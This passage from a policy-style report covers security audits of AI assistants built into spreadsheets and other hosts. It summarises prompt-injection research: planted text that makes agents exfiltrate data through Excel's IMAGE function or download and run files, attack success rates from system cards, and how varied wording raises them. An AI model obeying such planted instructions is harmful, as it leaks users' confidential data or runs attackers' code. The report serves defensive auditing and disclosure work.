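A program's false-positive rate depends heavily on what it analyzes. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran LLMSmith on their own 20 agents, it produced 10 correct reports and 332 false ones. It also missed 25 known flaws, 16 of them because its list of sinks had only three entries. An auditor who leaves IMAGE out of the inventory would miss it in the same way, however carefully they tested the other features.

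Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 34 of 35 known flaws, or 97 per cent, but it probably missed others. They checked a random sample of 83 of the roughly 790 places in the code that AgentFuzz had passed as harmless, and one was vulnerable. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws, and its detection rate would be about 78 per cent. This estimate rests on a single case, so the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 50.

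The flaw in that sample was that the agent stored the attacker's text during one exchange and acted on it only in a later one. Delays like this are common in host applications, where a document may sit in storage until another program reads it.

Of the 365 flaws ChainFuzzer found, 302 needed more than one tool. This is its main result and the one most relevant to inherited capabilities. In the paper's leading example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let a stranger's file run on the user's computer. ChainFuzzer can follow data that one tool saves in a file and another reads back, which resembles the way a formula passes from an assistant to Excel. It also tests attacks through outside content, which accounted for 140 of the flaws, whereas LLMSmith and AgentFuzz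 assume that the attacker types prompts directly into the app.

Even so, ChainFuzzer only follows steps that are the agent's own tools. If an assistant's only tool writes to cells, ChainFuzzer would find no sink in the tool's code, because the code that contacts the network is in Excel. These programs also analyse source code, and an outside auditor doesn't have Excel's. They could help an assistant's maker check its declared tools before release, but somebody would still have to test the host.

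*Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) shows how laborious that is. It examined "next edit suggestions", the changes that an AI code editor proposes while a programmer works, in Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Zed and Trae. These editors have no public interface for requesting suggestions from a program. Running all 410 test cases in all four editors would have taken 1,640 manual sessions, so the researchers chose a smaller set that covered each type of risk and ran those by hand. They tested the suggestions themselves, not features such as schema downloads.

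Two other papers study flaws that people have already reported. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined security advisories on GitHub and found that long-established types of weakness dominate, including code injection and command injection. Testers' existing methods should therefore still catch many of the flaws. However, the study provides little evidence about features like IMAGE, which rarely receive an advisory. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected 116 known flaws to measure how well AI models repair them, a task that starts only after someone has found the flaw.

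### What a small trial can establish

Some host behaviour is fixed, so a single careful test is enough. If Excel requests a picture's address once, it will almost certainly do so again under the same settings. Repeated trials matter where the behaviour depends on a model's output, such as whether the assistant follows a planted instruction or shows a warning.

PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork worked in all five trials. If its true success rate is p, the chance of five successes is p⁵. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval excludes any rate that would produce a result this extreme less than 2.5 per cent of the time. Solving p⁵ = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.48, so the interval runs from about 48 to 100 per cent.

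Wu and colleagues call a prompt reliable if it takes an agent through a chain of tools in five out of five attempts. A prompt that works only 80 per cent of the time would pass that test about one time in three.

A safeguard that passes every test may still fail in use. Suppose an approval prompt appears in all 100 test runs. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 per cent. The prompt could therefore still fail about three times in every hundred. (With the stricter 2.5 per cent cut-off used above, the limit is 3.6 per cent.) By the statistical "rule of three", the upper limit after n runs without a failure is roughly 3 divided by n, so showing that a prompt fails less than once in a thousand times takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If a company's staff trigger the prompt 10,000 times a month, a 3 per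 cent failure rate, which the 100 test runs did not rule out, would mean 300 failures a month.

For an auditor, then, one success proves that a route is open, while a run of failures only makes it less likely.

These calculations also assume that every run is alike and that the runs don't influence one another. An attacker's attempts don't fit these assumptions, because someone who fails can study the refusal, change the wording and try again, and only needs to succeed once. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of changing the wording on 100 flaws that they had already confirmed, with five attempts at each. Repeating the same attack text worked in 18.2 per cent of attempts, while using five different versions worked in 88.6 per cent. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of variation, because ChainFuzzer had used variation to confirm the flaws. But a tester who had tried only the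 original wording would have badly underestimated the danger.

### Do more resistant models make the audit unnecessary?

If models stopped following planted instructions, host features would be much less useful to attackers, and the time an audit takes might be better used elsewhere. Recent test results give this objection some support. AI developers publish these results in system cards, which are reports on the tests they ran on a new model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* summarises the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8. In tests of browser use without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 50.7 per cent against the earlier Sonnet 4.6. With safeguards on, the figure for Opus 4.8 was 0.5 per cent.

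Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. In coding tests where the attacker adapts, attacks succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time, down from 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8, according to a summary of the system card by Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic has since released two further versions, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so these figures may already understate how resistant its current models are.

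An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can still succeed over many, and sending 200 emails costs almost nothing. If attempts were independent, an attack with a 0.5 per cent chance of success would work at least once in 200 attempts about 63 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, as an Anthropic system card from February shows. VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time and 200 attempts raised that to 78.6 per cent. If those attempts had been independent, success would have been nearly certain well before the 200th, so some of the test situations must have been much harder to attack than others. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was still 57.1 per cent. These results are for an older model, but they show that a single-attempt success rate is a poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker.

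The results also depend on how the attack arrives. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 seldom failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An embedded assistant receives most of its untrusted text through tools and outside content. The card for the earlier GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks against connectors. None of these figures describes a model inside a spreadsheet, and an auditor can't assume that a rate measured in a browser will apply there. The results also depend on whether the product runs the model with the developer's safeguards and whether users can pick an older model, as they could in Claude for Excel.

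OpenAI's alignment tests examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that in these tests "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to tests of prompt injection.

An assistant that resists planted text can also leak information when there is no attacker, for example by guessing image URLs from the names of secret products.

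The objection is right about priorities, though. A more resistant model makes each route less likely to be used, so an organisation with limited time can reasonably accept a minor entry that it would have restricted two years ago. It still has good reason to close a route that could expose payroll or start a program, even if the rate is well under 1 per cent.

### Testing again after a change

A test result describes one combination of model, host and add-ins, and any of the three can change.

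A new model can change how the assistant handles approvals. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says the model behaves differently from earlier ones in several ways, and lists approvals and instructions written for earlier models among the areas that need attention. If an assistant asks permission only because its written instructions require it, a model update could change how often it asks. Approvals that ordinary code enforces shouldn't change, but a quick check would confirm this.

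A host update mostly affects the routes themselves, by adding functions or changing defaults. The tester then needs to repeat the direct tests for the affected features, which usually take one run each. The same applies to a new or updated add-in.

This division keeps the work manageable. Suppose an inventory has 40 entries and a model's decision matters in ten of them. Running each of those ten entries 100 times after a model update takes 1,000 runs, which is practical only if the tester can automate them. The other 30 need a single run each when the host changes. If the host offers no way to automate the test, as with the editors in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, the tester can start with the entries that could do the most damage.

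Vendors don't always announce updates. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and the ReLeak flaws on its own servers, and a harmful change could also arrive without notice. Regularly scheduled tests would catch some of these changes. They should include routes that a vendor has already fixed, because Bing passed on stolen data again after the SearchLeak fix.

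## Who is responsible for the audit

Someone has to write the inventory, run the tests, and repeat both when the software changes. The host's maker, the assistant's maker, the customer's administrator, and the user can each do part of this work, but each can reasonably argue that one of the others should do it.

### The host's maker

Microsoft knows Excel's functions, the settings that control them and the services that process a workbook after someone saves it. Outsiders have to infer much of this from help pages and experiments. One inventory from Microsoft could also serve every assistant that runs in Excel, so each assistant's maker wouldn't have to compile its own. Only the host's maker can change the feature itself, for example by having Excel warn users whenever an add-in writes an image formula.

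Microsoft could answer that IMAGE caused little trouble until other companies connected language models to it. A stricter default would also inconvenience people who have never installed an assistant. A third party can change its assistant's model, tools and approval prompts without telling Microsoft, and what the assistant can do depends on all three.

Marketplace reviews may only partly solve this problem. Microsoft and Google could ask each developer who distributes an add-in through their marketplaces which host features the assistant's tools can trigger. But Google's marketplace carried the ChatGPT add-on even though its listing didn't mention scripts. A review before listing also can't catch later changes on the developer's servers. OpenAI could remove the scripts without changing the listed permissions, so a developer could presumably add an ability in the same way.

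Administrators can install some add-ins without going through a marketplace. For Claude for Excel, Anthropic offers a manifest, a file that describes the add-in to Office, which administrators can upload themselves. Anthropic recommends this when the add-in doesn't appear because an organisation has blocked its users from the Office Store. A company that closed the store out of caution could then have to rely on its own administrator to review the add-in.

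### The assistant's maker

The assistant's maker creates the new use of the host's features and decides when it begins. It can also restrict the assistant without removing features from people who type their own formulas. In the Claude, Ramp and ChatGPT spreadsheet cases, the company that made the assistant issued the fix.

The audit is difficult mainly because a company other than the assistant's developer may control the host. Anthropic supports Claude in Excel on the web, Windows, Mac and iPad, and these versions don't always behave alike. For instance, WEBSERVICE returns no results on a Mac. Anthropic would have to repeat many of its tests on all four versions, and again when Microsoft updates any of them. A small developer might not have enough staff to do this.

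Even if someone else does the audit, the assistant's maker has to say what the assistant can do. PromptArmor complained that OpenAI's documentation for the Google Sheets add-on covered only functional limitations and data handling, and left out sensitive capabilities such as running scripts. An administrator who followed the documentation carefully would have left the most dangerous capability out of the inventory.

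### The administrator and the user

Only the customer knows which workbooks are confidential, which add-ins its departments have installed and which settings it has changed. Cloud companies commonly divide security on this basis and call it "shared responsibility". The provider secures the service, and the customer looks after its data, accounts and settings. An inherited capability is hard to place in that division. IMAGE is part of the service, but the choice to leave linked data types enabled is a setting, so each side can reasonably think the other is dealing with it.

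Administrators also lack information about what the add-in does. Claude for Excel doesn't appear in Anthropic's audit logs for Enterprise customers or in the Compliance API, and it doesn't follow an organisation's data retention rules. The add-in stores conversations in the user's browser, and clearing the browser's data deletes them. Only Enterprise customers can send activity records to their own monitoring systems, so an administrator on the Team plan could run tests before installing the add-in but would struggle to find out what it did afterwards.

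Leaving the audit to customers also wastes a lot of effort. If 5,000 companies use the same assistant in the same host, most of their inventories will be identical. Few of them employ anyone who could trace a request from a cell to an outside server.

The argument for relying on users is that they choose the file and may remember where it came from. Anthropic accordingly tells people to use Claude only with trusted spreadsheets. But users can't see white text on a white background, and most have no reason to know that a formula can send data out. Anthropic tells customers who ask about sensitive data that the add-in "works within your existing security framework" and that they should follow their organisation's policies. This doesn't help an organisation whose policies predate assistants that write formulas. Reports from users who notice odd edits are useful but don't amount to an audit.

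### How reports reached someone who could act

When researchers report a flaw, the company's response gives some idea of whether anybody there already considered the feature their job. Four cases have dated records:

| | Maker of the host | Maker of the assistant | Reported | Response | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp's Sheets AI | Ramp | Ramp | 19 February 2026 | Confirmed receipt on day 23 | Day 25 |
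| ChatGPT for Google Sheets | Google | OpenAI | 8 May 2026 | Only an automated reply by day 19, when PromptArmor published | After publication |
| Links in Copilot's diagrams | Microsoft | Microsoft | 15 August 2025 | Confirmed the flaw on day 24 | By day 42 |
| Copilot Cowork's sandbox | Microsoft | Microsoft | 24 June 2026 | Asked for more information on day 30 | Confirmed on day 56 |

Ramp needed only two days after acknowledging the report. PromptArmor had sent two reminders, and Ramp told it that the report had arrived while the company was switching disclosure programmes. OpenAI's automated reply confirmed which channel it wanted researchers to use. PromptArmor said it preferred email, wrote again on 12 and 18 May, and published on 27 May. OpenAI's security team blamed "a crack in our disclosure pipeline" in its reply on Hacker News.

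In both cases the fix seems to have been quick, and most of the delay came before anyone who could make it had dealt with the report. OpenAI promised to review its other products. That kind of inventory could have found the problem earlier, but OpenAI's statement included no date for the review and no commitment to publish the results.

Microsoft had trouble reproducing the attack that Logue reported, and Logue sent video evidence before the company confirmed it, according to Cyber Security News. Some delay is understandable, because a flaw that requires a workbook, an email search and a diagram is harder to demonstrate than one in a single program.

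The dates come from the researchers, and four cases are too few to compare companies. Still, the cases suggest that an organisation needs a working way to receive reports, whatever it decides about audits. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (July 2026), written with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, advised suppliers to publish a disclosure policy and define how they sort reports, fix flaws and assign CVE numbers.

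### When one company makes both

In principle, the easiest case is when one company makes both the assistant and its host, as Ramp and Microsoft do. The company has no separate host maker to pass the work to, and it can make a fix wherever that takes the least effort, whether in the assistant, the host or the service between them.

In a large company, the assistant and the host usually belong to different teams, as the repeated trouble with Bing suggests. Common ownership helps only if someone has the authority to examine both products together and require changes to either.

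Two problems in Copilot Cowork show how much depends on whether a problem is called a vulnerability or a design risk. PromptArmor reported the sandbox flaw to Microsoft as a vulnerability, and Microsoft fixed it. The sandbox was supposed to block network access and didn't, so there was little to argue about. PromptArmor published the message attack as a design risk, to tell users about "the risks they are accepting". The article has no disclosure timeline for that attack and reports no fix.

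That wording leaves the risk with the customer, who couldn't change the approval rule. It may also be too generous to Microsoft, because Cowork's exception for messages to oneself contradicted Microsoft's documentation, and someone could have reported that as a bug.

### What bug bounties reward

Many companies pay outsiders who report flaws. The rules of these **bug bounties** influence where researchers spend their time and show which problems a company is willing to take responsibility for.

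Logue's report earned no bounty because Copilot was out of scope "at the time", in the words of daily.dev's summary. Microsoft fixed the flaw anyway, so it didn't disclaim responsibility. But a researcher who works for bounties would have had good reason to study a different product.

Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) announced in December that the company had widened its vulnerability awards to cover all its online services by default, including new ones from the day of release. A critical vulnerability that directly affects one of these services can earn an award even if the faulty code belongs to another company or an open-source project. Tom Gallagher, who runs Microsoft's security response centre, explained that vulnerabilities often emerge "at the seams where components interact", and the capabilities an assistant inherits from its host are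 a good example.

The new policy led to more than 300 additional reports and more than $800,000 in awards, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. Those awards were about 4 per cent of the more than $20 million Microsoft paid out over the year.

A separate programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot had narrower terms. It ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026, only for participants in a live hacking event. The scope covered Copilot in Excel, Outlook, Teams and several other hosts, but Microsoft listed types of report that might not earn an award. Four of them could catch findings about inherited capabilities:

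- Microsoft can deal with the problem by changing its documentation, without changing the product.
- The problem depends on how the user has configured the product, or on extensive or unlikely actions by the user.
- The problem lies in certain third-party software.
- Microsoft is already working on a broad remedy for that category of flaw.

Each exclusion makes sense, since a company doesn't want to pay for every complaint about a help page, but the exclusion for documentation discourages useful work. A researcher who discovers that an assistant can trigger an undocumented feature has found a feature that belongs in an inventory, but may earn nothing if Microsoft responds by documenting it. Microsoft did say that it reviewed every submission and that reports outside this programme could qualify under its standard award policy.

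The programme also offered up to $30,000 for reports of code injection but no more than $8,000 for reports of information disclosure, which was the result of most of the attacks on Copilot's answers. A researcher might earn more by reporting the relay, in which a company's server fetches an address the attacker chose, as in the Bing cases. This is a known type of flaw called server-side request forgery, and the top award for it was $20,000.

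Bounties bring in skilled people the company could never hire. But those people choose their own targets and stop once they find something, so a long list of paid bounties doesn't mean anyone has checked all of a host's features.

### Who decides whether a feature is a vulnerability

A CVE entry names an affected product, which in practice shows who is responsible for the vulnerability. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign CVE numbers, and many software makers are the authority for their own products. These authorities follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August.

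The rules define a vulnerability partly as a set of conditions that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". A feature that works as designed can therefore still qualify, but somebody has to identify the policy it allows someone to violate. Under the rules, an authority should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it leads to unexpected or poorly documented security behaviour, and may decline to do so if the default is consistently well documented and widely known.

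Two reports of the same attack using Excel's IMAGE function could have different outcomes. Microsoft documents that IMAGE loads pictures from the web, so a report about that alone would probably be rejected. A report would have a better chance if it showed that Excel gives no warning in a new workbook, although the setting's description suggests that it will.

Another rule allows an authority to recognise a new vulnerability in an old design when outside conditions change. Its examples include encryption methods that faster computers have made insecure. Giving an AI model control of a spreadsheet's cells looks like a comparable change, but this is an inference, since the rule doesn't mention assistants.

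Bypassing an inherently imperfect detection method should not normally qualify for a CVE number. A report that planted text got past a classifier would therefore be weak by itself, while a report of the route by which the data left could qualify. This puts the attention on the application. The AI working group of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, similarly reported to it in October 2025 that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). NVIDIA, which makes the chips that run many of these models, also argues that AI models don't fit the purpose of CVE numbers, because most attacks on the models exploit expected behaviour.

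The authority with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign a number to a vulnerability. This authority is often the product's maker, which is then the first to judge whether its own feature is a flaw. If the flaw is already public and the authority refuses to assign a number or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a higher body in the programme. If the flaw isn't yet public and the maker denies that it exists, the researcher has to start a dispute. Other authorities should accept a maker's statement that a vulnerability exists, but no rule obliges them to accept a denial.

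Older guidance gave vendors more control. Under NIST's description of the process, the vendor must acknowledge the vulnerability, and a design flaw that violates its governing security policy gets no number. Anyone who learned the process from that description might not bother to report an inherited capability.

When several products share a fault, they share one number if they contain the same vulnerable code. Each gets its own number if it is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality and there is a safe way to use it. The schema downloads that Marzouk found in code editors are hard to classify. Cursor turned the downloads off, so there was a safe way to use the feature, which suggests a number for each product. But Cursor is built from VS Code's source code, which suggests a single shared number. An authority that can't tell whether products share the vulnerable code should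 assign separate numbers.

The numbers in Marzouk's study predate these rules, which don't apply retroactively. Under either version of the rules, a maker may fix its product without an entry appearing, as the makers of GitHub Copilot and Kiro did with the schema problem. Microsoft, by contrast, assigned a single number, CVE-2026-24299, to several Copilot issues covered in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, including data that leaked through HTML previews.

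Flaws that a company fixes on its own servers used to be a larger gap in CVE records, because customers have nothing to install. Microsoft began publishing CVE entries for some of them in June 2024 and Google followed, according to minutes of the CVE Board. The current rules also forbid a numbering authority from refusing to assign a CVE number solely because a product uses AI or runs in the cloud. This helps auditors, who can look up how EchoLeak or SearchLeak worked before testing a similar product.

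Practice probably still varies. When the AI working group asked its members which cases deserved a CVE number, the answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to minutes the CVE Program published in January 2025. Under the rules, an authority that can't decide after a reasonable effort should assign a number.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and hardware sold in the EU. It places the main duties on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even for free. Under this definition, Microsoft would be the manufacturer of Excel, and Anthropic would be the manufacturer of Claude for Excel. Neither the user nor a customer's administrator who installs the two together would be a manufacturer.

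Manufacturers must assess a product's cybersecurity risks and take the results into account from planning through maintenance. The product must be secure in its intended use and under conditions the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. The Act defines foreseeable use to include the likely results of "technical operations or interactions", and foreseeable misuse to include interaction with other systems.

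None of these provisions mentions an assistant that triggers a host's features, but they seem broad enough to include one. After several years of published attacks, neither manufacturer could easily call the combination unforeseeable. If that reading is right, Anthropic's assessment would have to cover what Excel does with a formula, and Microsoft's would have to cover add-ins that write formulas for a model. Both would have this duty, and the Act's definitions don't specify how two manufacturers should share it.

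Adding an assistant to an existing program might also count as a "substantial modification", which is a change after release that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. If a host's maker adds its own assistant, it might therefore have to re-examine features it assessed years earlier. This too is an inference, and a company could argue that a spreadsheet's purpose stays the same whether a person or an assistant fills in the cells.

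The Act also has a rule about third-party components, which Huehn's *CRA for Manufacturers* divides into four duties: to report a vulnerability in the component, remedy it, share the remedy with the component's maintainer, and do so in a machine-readable format. The rule fits an editor built from VS Code's source code better than it fits an add-in such as Claude for Excel, because Excel isn't a component of the add-in.

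These product rules don't apply until December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and covers products already on the market. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

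A vulnerability triggers this duty only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. Researchers' attacks on their own test accounts don't meet that condition, so Ramp and OpenAI would probably not have had to report anything even if the duty had applied in the spring of 2026. The deadlines would matter a great deal after a real theft, and a company that takes 23 days to acknowledge an email would be badly prepared to meet a 24-hour deadline.

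Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk system covered by both laws counts as meeting those requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's own requirements and its EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the necessary level of protection. An assistant for general office work is unlikely to be high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants in a spreadsheet could be.

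Article 25 of the AI Act also calls for a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools and components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Such an agreement between an assistant's maker and a host's maker would solve much of the problem of undocumented features. But the article concerns only high-risk systems, and the host's maker isn't obviously a supplier to an add-in that runs inside its product.

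### Dividing the work

Published proposals assign the audit to different parties. Marzouk's "Secure for AI" principle gives it to the makers of products that agents will operate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations that use agents to include only components they fully understand. Microsoft's bounty policy invites outside researchers to look for flaws where components meet and commits Microsoft to fixing the critical ones, but only after someone finds them.

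The division of responsibility below is an inference from the cases and rules above. It assigns each party the work it already has the information or the controls to do.

| Party | Work it could do | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Host's maker | List the features that contact servers, start programs or reach other files; offer controls that apply only to content written by software | Notice of which tools an assistant has |
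| Assistant's maker | Test its tools in every supported version of the host; block what users don't need; document the rest | The host's list, and early access to updates |
| Administrator | Add the organisation's own add-ins and confidential data; test with its actual settings | Both makers' lists, and usable logs |
| User | Judge individual requests; report unexpected edits | Approval prompts that show where data will go |

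When different companies make the assistant and the host, the assistant's maker seems the best choice to lead the audit. It decides when the assistant is released, so it can make the audit a condition of release. It can also block a feature for the assistant alone, even if the host's maker does nothing. A company that makes both would do the work in the first two rows and would need to name one person accountable for the result.

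Attackers can already read a host's help pages, and Anthropic's list of spreadsheet functions has been public for months. This weakens the objection, which a host's maker might raise, that a public list of risky features would help attackers. Publishing undocumented features could help them more, so the host's maker could share those privately with assistant makers.

Customers have some influence over whether this happens. A large buyer could ask both makers for their lists before signing a contract and require notice when either list changes. Small companies can't negotiate such terms, but they would benefit if the makers responded by publishing their lists.

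Host updates would remain the hardest part to coordinate. Unless Microsoft gives Anthropic a preview of a new Excel function, customers may have the function before anyone has checked what Claude can do with it. Limiting Claude to approved functions would protect customers in the meantime.
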